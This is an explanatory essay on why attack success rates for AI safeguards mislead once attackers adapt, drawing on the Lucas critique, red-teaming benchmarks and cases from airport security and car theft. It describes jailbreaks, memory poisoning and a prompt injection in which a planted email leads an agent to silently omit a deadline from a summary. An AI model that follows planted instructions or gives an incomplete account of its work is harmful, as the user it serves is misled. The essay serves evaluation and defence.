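# Measuring AI Safeguards When Attackers Respond to the Measurement

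## Safeguards, attacks and how success rates are measured

A safeguard is any measure that a developer or operator takes to stop misuse of an AI system. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, add safeguards because many of the models' skills can be used to help or to harm. A model that can find a flaw in a company's software can help an engineer repair it or a thief break in. To learn how well a safeguard works, developers and outside testers attack it and measure how often they get through. People use this attack success rate to compare models or argue about whether one is fit for release.

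Such a rate describes the attacks the testers ran. After release, people pick their own attacks and soon find out what the new safeguard blocks. Economists call this general problem the Lucas critique, in which a relation estimated under one policy may fail under the next because people adjust to the new policy.

### The safeguards on a current system

Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, has a fairly typical set of safeguards. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests. Separate classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that run during the conversation, check what the user asks and what the model produces. If the exchange looks harmful, they block it, and the request goes to an older, less capable model. Anthropic also analyzes past conversations for patterns of misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these layers and concedes that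 none is a perfect defense alone. Access control is a further layer. Anthropic offers the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

Other safeguards sit outside the model. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the model, the product around it, and the whole system, which includes monitoring and engineering staff. Operators can patch the system or ban a user, but a test of the model alone doesn't cover these responses. An AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account) can also have tool-permission rules, which forbid certain actions or require the user's approval first.

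### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a publisher's chatbot might be instructed not to reveal the ending of a new novel. It refuses when a reader asks for the ending outright, but reveals it when the reader asks for a bedtime story in which a librarian dreams the last chapter. Most jailbreaks work only for a narrow kind of request. Developers worry more about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many harmful requests.

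In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message in the inbox, disguised as marketing, contains instructions to mark a deadline reminder as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks complete, so the user misses the deadline.

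The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection. This affects measurement because a jailbreaker reads each answer and can try again at once, while someone who plants text in an email often cannot see what the agent did with it. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a document can also corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. A test that stops at the end of the conversation would count that attack as unsuccessful.

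### A static test, step by step

A static test runs a fixed set of attacks that the testers chose without regard to the safeguard being tested. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one in unusual detail.

The testers started with a public pool of about 12,000 harmful requests and kept those that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely. They ranked these by how many models had responded safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 requests for each of eleven kinds of harm, 264 in all.

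MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark, takes known attack techniques from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. For each technique, it picks the settings that worked best on three trial models. The testers sent every request to eight models in plain words, then sent it again using the attack techniques. Each exchange was one message and one reply, and nobody adjusted an attack after it failed.

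A panel of language models then judged the replies. Each reply got two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for giving usable help with it. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either score makes the reply a violation. What remains is arithmetic:

attack success rate = violating replies to attacks ÷ all judged replies to attacks

This is a rate per attempt, and it averaged 18.65% across the eight models, compared with 11.08% for the same requests in plain words. Role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks and several other categories succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, so a different mix of attacks would have changed the average even with the same models.

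An attacker who knew those figures would be unlikely to spread their effort evenly across the list. Their best response is the attack that serves them best given the safeguard in place, and it may not be on the list. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attackers, who change their attack in response to the safeguard, have got past defenses whose reported attack success rate was zero.

### Attempts or goals

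Attack success rates depend heavily on the denominator. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 people made 271,588 prompt injection attempts on 13 models and submitted 67,634 of them for a formal verdict. They succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants were trying to bring about 37 harmful actions, and they succeeded at least once on 35.1% of these against Opus 4.5 and on all of them against Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same contrast from an earlier and larger competition, where some 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded (roughly 3.4%), yet every model failed at least once on every target behaviour.

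Simple probability accounts for much of this. If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%. An attacker who makes 90 attempts then has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

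Real goals differ in difficulty, though, which greatly changes how many of them attackers achieve over repeated attempts. Two systems can both fail on 1% of attempts, one because each of a hundred goals succeeds 1% of the time, and the other because a single goal always succeeds and the remaining 99 never do. After 90 attempts at every goal, attackers will have achieved about 60% of the goals on the first system and 1% on the second. Opus 4.5 seems to lie in between. It faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of about 324 per goal. At a uniform 0.5% success rate, attackers should have achieved about 80% of the goals, but they achieved 35.1%. Participants chose which goals to work on, so uneven effort may explain part of the difference.

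When success rates are based on different numbers of attempts, an attack can look more effective just because it had more tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a published result in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 sampled replies per goal to choose from, and the second had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent undisguised requests to an older model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, under a slightly different judge.

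The number of attempts is one part of an attack budget, which also includes the time, money, skill and access that a test allows or a real attacker has. A success rate per goal means little unless the budget is reported with it.

### Who decides that an attack worked

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models and scored the results with three judges. The first judge counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third is a language model that uses a rubric to assess whether the reply refused and, if not, how specific and convincing it was. For three of the attacks, the share of goals that counted as successes was as follows.

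| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Model with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under the phrase check and last under the rubric. The researchers read 50 of the final replies to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The trained classifier was stricter than the rubric on the science-fiction replies, passing none of them while the rubric passed more than a third.

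Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for what such errors do to a rate per attempt:

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. False positives inflate the measured rate most when the safeguard is strong. If the true rate is 1%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and counts 5% of failures as successes will report 5.9% on average.

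The formula also reveals an inconsistency in the MLCommons figures. On a sample of replies with human labels, the benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe replies. If those error rates held across the whole test, the measured violation rate would be at least 37.9%, even for models that never misbehave. The measured rate was 18.65%. The judge must therefore err less often on the full test than on the sample, perhaps because the full test contains more plain refusals, so the sample's error rates cannot be used to correct the measured rate. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as precise and put more trust in comparisons with a reference model.

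Judges can also mistake harmful text for harmless text. According to *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text reversed the verdicts of language-model judges between 57% and 100% of the time.

People also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. When a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that it was not one. The spokesperson said the model had kept talking despite its own refusals, but the method had not bypassed the separate classifiers or shown meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Whether that counts as success depends on the definition, which testers need to write down before the test. They also need to define which requests count as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" political requests from one study's test set and found only one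 that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied.

### The price in false refusals

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. An evaluation should therefore report both the attack success rate and the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. Operators can trade one against the other by changing the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request.

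Anthropic has moved that line several times. After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. At launch, the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic later moved the line the other way for biology, so that far fewer benign requests trigger the classifier. Success rates measured before and after such a change are hard to compare unless false refusal rates are reported too.

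Three of the eight models in the MLCommons test gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreak attacks than to plain requests. They may be robust, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or they may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains. Testing the models on harmless requests in the same disguises would help distinguish these explanations.

### Who attacks, and what the tests miss about them

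Casual users mostly copy a trick from the internet, try it a few times and stop. Skilled individuals invent techniques, and a few such people can matter a lot. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of near-identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and four people had written every attack in four of those families. Organised groups, such as criminal gangs and state agencies, can bring staff, money and patience. Chu cites Anthropic's disclosure of an espionage campaign that attackers orchestrated with AI.

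Many of the numbers come from paid testers, whose aims differ from those of real attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest whose organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, but a real attacker doesn't care how short a prompt is. Such contests have become routine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of one prompt-injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026.

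Competitors also work under easier conditions than criminals do. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, they saw the agent's conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, so the organisers call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That seems right when considering information, but it is less convincing when considering effort, because successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the contest ended, and an organised group could have kept trying.

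Real attackers also respond to what defenders do. Once a safeguard is in use, they may switch technique, move to another AI system, try harder or give up. They may respond to the test itself too, because published results can reveal which models are weak and which techniques work. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret for this reason and to stop developers from training models on them.

All this bears on the choice of estimand, the exact quantity that a test is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to fix what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue, and under what constraints and resources. For a static test the answer is roughly the average success of listed techniques on listed requests, within a stated number of tries. That is a perfectly good quantity, but a deployer needs a different one. For a safeguard s, it might be written as

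H(s) = Σ n(s) × q(s) × h(s)

with the sum running over the groups of attackers. For each group, n is the number of harmful goals that its members pursue on this system, q the share that they achieve with their best response and their own budget, and h the average harm of a success, beyond what they could have done without the system. The last condition matters in practice: when Anthropic checked the Amazon report, it found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. A static test bears only on q, and only for attacks that somebody has already thought of, while all three quantities can change when the safeguard does. The deployer has to ask how large H(s) will be with the new safeguard in place, or in plain words, how much harm gets through after release.

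## The Lucas critique and tests built from past attacks

To estimate H(s) before release, a deployer has to predict how people will behave under a safeguard they have not yet encountered. Governments have a similar problem whenever they change a tax or the way they set interest rates. In the early 1970s, many economists predicted the effects of such changes with large statistical models fitted to postwar data. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that these models could forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for choosing between policies.

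### Lucas's argument

The models described the economy with an equation of the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, such as output, prices and employment. x(t) covers what comes from outside the model, including government policy, and ε(t) is random noise. The economist chooses the form of the function F. θ is a set of numbers that describe how people behave, such as how much of an extra dollar of income households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data. To evaluate a policy, they substituted the planned taxes or interest rates for x(t), kept θ fixed and ran the equation forward.

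Lucas objected to holding θ fixed when policy changes. F and θ summarize the decisions of households and firms, who do what is best for them given what they expect, including what they expect of policy. A household that expects a tax cut to last will spend more of it than one that expects the cut to end next year. A government that estimates θ from a period of lasting tax cuts will therefore overestimate how much households will spend from a temporary one.

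To put this into the model, Lucas replaced the list of planned policy values with a rule:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

The parameter λ describes the rule, for example how sharply a central bank raises interest rates when inflation rises, and η(t) is noise in the policy. The economy then follows

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

A change in λ now affects both what the government does, x(t), and how people behave, θ(λ). The older method included only the change in x(t). Forecasting the whole effect requires knowing the function θ(λ), but data from a period with a single policy rule give only one point on it.

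The error can be large. An earlier study estimated the effect of a tax credit for business investment by assuming that firms expected the credit to be permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end will hurry to invest while it lasts. Using a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas calculated that a frequent, short-lived credit would raise firms' desired capital by about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that lasts a year on average and returns after about five years, the ratio was about 4.5. He thought a more realistic speed of adjustment would probably reduce these ratios somewhat, but the estimate based on a permanent credit would still be several times too low.

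The models still forecast well in the short run. Forecasters re-estimated their equations often and corrected for recent errors, so slow drift in θ had little effect on forecasts over a few quarters. Lucas accepted this success but denied that it was evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy.

### The Phillips curve and Fort Knox

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips fitted a curve to British data from 1861 to 1913 and found that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Others soon took such curves to mean that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

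Lucas showed how such a curve could appear in the data and still offer no lasting trade-off. In his model, sellers work in many separate markets. Each one sees the price of their own product but not the general price level. When the price goes up, the seller can't tell whether demand for the product has risen, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices have risen, which is not. So the seller makes an estimate based on experience. Let τ² be the variance of relative prices between markets and σ² the variance of the general price level around its expected value. If inflation averages π and people know it, then in logarithms

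output − trend = θβ × (inflation − π), where θ = τ² ÷ (σ² + τ²)

and β measures how strongly sellers respond to a price rise that they believe is particular to their product.

Suppose that β is 1, the two variances are equal, and inflation has averaged 2%. Then θβ is 0.5, and in a year when inflation happens to reach 6%, output is about 2% above trend. An economist who plots many such years will find a stable line. A government that reads the line as a trade-off might aim for 6% inflation every year and expect output to stay 2% above trend. But once sellers expect 6%, π is 6% and the extra output is zero. The economist measured the line correctly, but it held only under the old policy.

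The slope can change too. If government policy makes the general price level more erratic, and σ² grows to three times τ², θ falls from a half to a quarter. Sellers have learned to attribute most price rises to inflation, so they respond less to each one.

The gold vault at Fort Knox in Kentucky illustrates a similar point. Nobody has ever robbed it, because the guards deter would-be robbers. But someone looking only at the historical record would see zero robberies however much the government spent on guards, and could conclude that the guards are a waste of money. To predict what would happen without them, one has to ask what thieves want, what they would have to spend and risk, and how likely they would be to succeed. A thief's desire for gold is a policy-invariant parameter, a quantity that stays the same when the policy changes, unlike the number of robberies. An operator could make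 the same mistake by removing a classifier because the logs show few attempts at misuse.

### Earlier versions, and Goodhart's law

Trygve Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist, made a version of the argument before Lucas, in 1944, using the example of a car. A driver on a flat, dry road can measure precisely how speed depends on the pressure on the throttle, and can use that relation to drive. But the driver learns nothing about the engine from it, and the relation may fail as soon as someone alters a part. Lucas wrote that the major contributors to econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms, and he cited a 1953 essay by Jacob Marschak in particular.

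Marschak also offered a way to make the problem smaller. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, explains "Marschak's maxim" as the advice to look for the combinations of parameters that a policy question needs, which are often easier to estimate than each parameter separately. To predict the effect of a stricter classifier, a company may only need to know how many attackers would switch techniques if their current one stopped working, rather than have a full account of why people attack.

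People often mention the critique together with Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe the gaming of AI benchmarks as related to the Lucas critique. The two ideas overlap because in both, people respond to a policy and a past relationship stops holding.

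In safeguard testing, it helps to distinguish Goodhart's law from the Lucas critique, because different people adjust in each case. If a developer trains a model to refuse the prompts in a public benchmark, the score improves more than the safeguard does. This is Goodhart's law in its popular form, and it can happen without any attackers. The Lucas critique applies when attackers abandon a technique because the safeguard now blocks it. A forecast based on past attacks then fails, even if the developer never saw the test and nobody cared about the score. Keeping test prompts secret, as MLCommons does, makes it harder for developers to train on them but can't stop attackers from changing technique after release.

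Keeping tests secret may not fully solve the problem of developers responding to them, either. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which AI companies compete on benchmark scores. Switching from public to private test questions narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They present this as a hypothesis to investigate because the simulation makes many simplifying assumptions.

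### From economic policy to safeguards

No one seems to have applied the Lucas critique by name to tests of AI safeguards, so applying it here is an inference from economics. Researchers in neighbouring fields have come close. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) cites Lucas when discussing people who change their behaviour to get a better decision from an algorithm, and estimates a model of that manipulation from data. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) restates the critique for AI systems that learn to predict an economy. A system that has learned only the overall pattern under one policy will be biased under another, and more data from the old policy will not remove the bias.

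The parts of the argument correspond roughly as follows.

| In Lucas's model | In a safeguard test |
|---|---|
| Policy rule, λ | The safeguard |
| Households and firms | Attackers |
| Behaviour that depends on the rule, θ(λ) | Which techniques attackers use, and how often they attack |
| Data from the old policy | Attacks collected under the old safeguard |

Let w stand for a technique's share of all attempts and q for the share of attempts with that technique that succeed. A static test built from past attacks then estimates

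predicted rate = Σ w(old) × q(new)

where the sum runs over techniques, w(old) is the technique's share under the old safeguard and q(new) is its success rate against the new one. After deployment, the attack success rate per attempt is

rate in use = Σ w(new) × q(new)

The testers have updated q but kept w fixed, much as economists updated x(t) but kept θ fixed. The forecast can be wrong if the mix of techniques changes, if techniques that were not in the test enter the sum, or if the number of attempts, N, rises or falls. N matters because successes equal N × rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) models volume explicitly, with separate estimates for the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm.

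The assumption of fixed shares is sometimes explicit. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of software that detects prompt injections, models an attacker who draws from a fixed distribution over six types of attack, gets no feedback from the detector and does not adapt. The paper leaves adaptive attackers to other work. According to Chu, most security evaluations of AI agents use a fixed attack strategy.

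Many benchmarks do not even use past shares. They give every technique equal weight, so it's hard to read their averages as forecasts.

A larger collection of old attacks would not solve the problem. Vansteenberghe recounts a 1976 result in which the economist Thomas Sargent showed that two models can fit the data equally well under one policy even though only one of them would still hold if the policy changed. The same can happen with attack logs. Suppose two groups of attackers both use one popular technique 80% of the time. Members of the first group know little else and would give up if it stopped working, while members of the second know several techniques and use this one because it takes the least effort. The two groups could produce identical logs under the old safeguard, but a safeguard that blocks the popular technique would stop most of the first group's attacks, and the second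 group would switch to other techniques.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has sorted the attacks it saw under its old safeguard into three techniques. Technique A is quick and popular, B takes some skill, and C is slow and laborious. The company builds a new safeguard and replays the old attacks against it. The figures are invented.

| Technique | Share of past attempts | Success against the new safeguard | Share after deployment |
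|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1% | 10% |
| B | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| C | 5% | 60% | 60% |

The test predicts an attack success rate per attempt of

0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.05 × 60% = 0.8% + 3% + 3% = 6.8%

After release, people who used A find that it almost never works. Some learn B and more of them learn C, which gives the shares in the last column. The rate becomes

0.10 × 1% + 0.30 × 20% + 0.60 × 60% = 0.1% + 6% + 36% = 42.1%

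The rate is six times the forecast only because the share of attacks using each technique changed. The testers were right about every technique, and the safeguard is as strong as it was in the test.

The number of successful attacks depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. The company expected 10,000 attempts in the period after release, so it forecast 680 successes. If attackers still make 10,000 attempts, 4,210 succeed. But C takes more effort than A, so some people may decide that an attack is no longer worth the effort, which is deterrence. If attempts fall to 5,000, 2,105 succeed, about three times the forecast. If they fall to 1,000, 421 succeed, which is fewer than the company forecast even though the success rate is far higher. Successes equal the forecast at about 1,615 attempts.

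A safeguard can also be good even if the forecast about it was bad. Suppose the three techniques had succeeded 50%, 30% and 60% of the time against the old safeguard, so that 4,750 of 10,000 attempts (47.5%) succeeded. After release, 2,105 of 5,000 attempts succeeded, so the new safeguard cut successes by more than half. The company was right to deploy it, but the forecast error matters if the company relied on its forecast of 680 for another decision, such as releasing a more dangerous model behind the same safeguard.

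Fewer successes need not mean less harm, either, because harm per success is a separate term in the formula for H(s). The people who give up first may be merely curious, while those who persist with C may have the most serious aims, in which case 421 successes could do more harm than 680 would have. If the missing 9,000 attempts went to another company's model, harm from this system has fallen, but the world may be no safer. This is displacement, in which attackers move to another technique, target or system instead of stopping. The shift from A to C is another example.

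New techniques add uncertainty that the test can't measure. Suppose a fifth of attempts after release use a technique that was not in the logs, and the rest keep the mix in the last column. The overall success rate is then 33.7% plus a fifth of the new technique's unknown rate, so it lies between 33.7% and 53.7%.

Success rates within a technique may also shift. The 60% for C came from attacks by people who already knew how to use it, and newcomers may be clumsier. But replaying old attacks could also understate the success rate, because a live attacker can rewrite an attack that fails. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) makes this point about prompt injection benchmarks, whose attack text is fixed before anyone deploys the defense. They test whether the defense recognizes known injections, but not whether it still works once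 the attacker rephrases them.

If the company doesn't know how the mix of techniques will change, it can report from its replay test that the overall success rate for these three techniques will be between 1% and 60%, provided that each technique keeps its measured success rate. Vansteenberghe describes economists who similarly report every value that their data and defensible assumptions allow when the data don't determine a single number. The range looks much less impressive than 6.8%, but it contains the rate that attackers actually achieved. At the least, testers should publish the success rate for each technique, since a reader who sees only the 6.8% can't calculate the rate for other mixes.

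### When the critique matters little

A little arithmetic shows when the forecast will be close. Let D be the smallest share of attempts that must have changed technique to turn the old mix into the new one. If no new techniques appear and each technique's success rate holds, then

error in the rate ≤ D × (highest q − lowest q)

In the example, D is 70% and the success rates differ by 59 percentage points, so the error can be at most 41.3 points. The actual error was 35.3 points. If only 5% of attempts had moved, the error could have been at most about 3 points. *CyberWorld* (2026), on automated defense of computer networks, proves a related result. It separates the attacker's strategy from the mechanism that different attackers share, and shows that the change in what the defender faces is bounded by the change in strategy.

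The bound is also small when all techniques succeed about equally often. If A, B and C succeeded 5%, 6% and 7% of the time, the overall success rate would stay between 5% and 7% however attackers switched among them. So the success rate is easier to forecast for a safeguard that blocks every known technique about equally well than for one that nearly eliminates the most popular technique and leaves a laborious one open. Changes in the number of attacks and new techniques could still make the forecast wrong.

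Economists have mostly studied small changes in policy. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha, in a 2003 paper on "modest policy interventions", argued that the critique has little force when a change is too small to alter people's beliefs about the policy in force. They judged that many changes the US Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest in this sense. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, likewise note that forecasts which treat each policy move as a surprise remain sensible for modest interventions over short horizons, but that people would eventually learn from large or long ones that policy had changed. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, adds that such forecasts are least reliable for a series of moves that is large, persistent and all in one direction.

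By these standards, a slight adjustment to a classifier's threshold may well be modest. Few attackers would notice it, so old shares should remain a fair guide for a while. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the Amazon report is different, because anyone who relied on the technique it blocks has an obvious reason to try something else.

Slow learning can also keep old estimates useful for a while. Some economists of the 1970s hoped that θ would change gradually enough for the old models to stay roughly accurate for a few quarters. Lucas rejected this for two reasons. First, some policy changes make θ jump immediately. For example, when a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people go on spending much as before, so the share of their after-tax income that they spend rises at once. Second, even when behaviour does change slowly, a forecast that stops after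 a few quarters leaves out the policy's later harms. Similarly, a safeguard test that holds for only two weeks after release is useful for planning those two weeks, but it is a poor basis for a decision that can't be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights.

Slow learning also makes the path harder to predict. Lucas thought economists could forecast how people would respond to a new rule only if those people understood it, so he concluded that policymakers should explain their policies to the public. Safeguard developers can hardly do the same, because fully explaining a classifier would help attackers get past it. Attackers instead learn gradually and unevenly, by trial and error and from each other, and Lucas expected forecasts to fail when people learn this way.

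Evidence for the critique in economics is weaker than its fame suggests. In the 1990s Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature and found almost no studies that demonstrated it in real data. Vansteenberghe describes a disagreement that has continued since then. Jesper Lindé concluded in 2001 that the usual test can't detect the problem in samples as small as economists have. Glenn Rudebusch found in 2005 that the critique had only modest importance for models of monetary policy, and thought it unlikely that weak statistical tests explained this. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found that some models with explicit expectations, which should have been more stable when policy changed, may be less stable than simpler backward-looking ones. Using a structural model, which predicts behaviour from estimated parameters that are supposed to stay the same when policy changes, may therefore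 not avoid the problem.

Others think the effect is visible in the Phillips curve itself. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argue that the measured curve flattened because central banks became better at stabilizing inflation. If a bank offsets every surge in demand before prices rise, the data will show little connection between unemployment and inflation, even if the underlying connection has not weakened. Similarly, a company that tightens its classifier whenever attacks increase might see little relation between the classifier's strictness and the number of successful attacks, and wrongly conclude that strictness makes no difference.

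The weak results in economics are little comfort here, because attackers have more reason to respond than the people in those studies. Most households pay little attention to how a central bank sets interest rates, whereas an attacker is trying to get past the safeguard and runs into it on every failed attempt. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, similarly distinguish accidents from attacks at financial institutions that use AI agents. The timing of a faulty update is unrelated to anyone's plans, but an intentional attack turns "every parameter of nature into an attacker's choice".

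Most attackers also don't need to understand the safeguard or calculate carefully. Castañeda and Guerrero (2019), in *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation*, point out that a policy can change behaviour through people's preferences and imitation, as well as through the expectations that Lucas emphasized. They regard imitation as slow, since a norm takes time to form among officials or consumers. It may be much quicker among jailbreakers, because casual users mostly copy what they find online. One skilled person who gets technique C to work and posts a simple version could move thousands of attempts from A to C, even if the people making them have no idea why A stopped working.

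## How attackers change after a safeguard is deployed

Attackers who encounter a new safeguard can look for another technique, switch to a model with weaker protection, split a task into parts that look harmless, open new accounts, copy a method that worked for someone else, wait, or give up. AI companies have published examples of most of these responses, but hardly any figures on how common each is. The best measurements come from airport security and car theft, where researchers could count incidents for years before and after a new protective measure.

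### Metal detectors and terrorism

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Until then hijackers had seized more than 16 aircraft per quarter worldwide. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked at what happened to hijackings and also to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988, sorted by type of attack. Their method, a vector autoregression with interventions, predicts each type of attack from the recent history of all types. A simplified version with a single quarter of history is

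attacks of type i in quarter t = a(i) + Σ b(i,j) × attacks of type j in quarter t−1 + c(i) × D(t) + noise

where the sum runs over all types j. D(t) is 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards, so c(i) is the policy's immediate effect on attacks of type i. The b terms allow a change in one type of attack to carry over to others in later quarters.

Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports that after metal detectors were introduced, there were an estimated 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but almost 12 more hostage incidents that did not involve planes and 7 more assassinations. Counting only hijackings would have made the policy look like a great success, but these three categories together rose by about five incidents per quarter. The overall effect is less clear, because threats and incidents involving diplomats also fell. Still, Sandler judges that terrorists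 moved to attacks that harmed society more than the ones the detectors prevented.

After the US government fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three. But assassinations of diplomats and soldiers increased, because attackers could still reach them outside the compounds.

Some terrorists also found ways past the detectors by carrying plastic guns or bottles of flammable liquid. Others read about these methods in the news and copied them. The timing of attacks changed too. After the US bombed Libya in 1986, terrorism rose, then returned to its old level within months. Sandler explains this partly by groups bringing forward attacks they had planned for later. A drop in attacks can therefore be a pause while attackers rebuild their resources. Two 1984 US laws that raised penalties and offered rewards had no measurable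 effect on attacks against Americans. Most of these attacks took place abroad, where the attackers had little reason to expect that a US court would try them.

The figures for metal detectors are less certain than they look. They come from one change on one date, and other things were also discouraging hijackers, such as Cuba making hijacking a crime, after which fewer of them tried to divert planes there. An earlier estimate that Sandler cites put the fall in hijackings at almost 11 per quarter instead of 14. Public Safety Canada, summarizing a systematic review of counter-terrorism research, found almost no high-quality evaluations. It accepted that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but said only that attackers may switch to other attacks. Criminologists have also found many cases of the opposite effect, a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime falls at unprotected targets.

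### Car trackers that thieves could not see

Lojack is a small radio transmitter that an installer hides somewhere in a car. When the owner reports the car stolen, police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. They recover 95% of stolen cars with Lojack, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall. Nothing on the outside of the car shows that it has Lojack.

The Lojack car tracker was introduced in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that where it became available, car theft fell sharply in central cities and more modestly in the rest of the state. Other crimes barely changed, so thieves don't seem to have moved to the suburbs or taken up burglary instead. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports one fewer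 theft per year for every three trackers in central cities. Since the tracker's introduction, car theft had fallen by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach, although other causes may have contributed.

Only about 2% of cars had a tracker, so it may seem surprising that they had such a large effect. The chance that any one stolen car had a tracker was small, but professional thieves and the "chop shops" that dismantle cars for parts handle many of them. If a shop takes in 50 cars a year and 2% have trackers, the chance of getting at least one is

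1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

One such car can lead the police to the whole business. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack helped them break up 53 chop shops.

In Mexico, by contrast, the same device mostly displaced thefts to other cars. Ford was the only customer at first and installed Lojack in all new cars of certain models in certain states. Its dealers advertised which models had it, so thieves could tell which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) compared thefts by model and state as the program expanded. Theft risk for the protected cars fell by about 55%, but additional thefts of unprotected cars in neighbouring states offset most of this reduction. The increase was especially large for the same Ford models, which dealers in those states sold without Lojack. Gonzalez-Navarro found no significant change in distant states, or for other cars in the states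 with Lojack.

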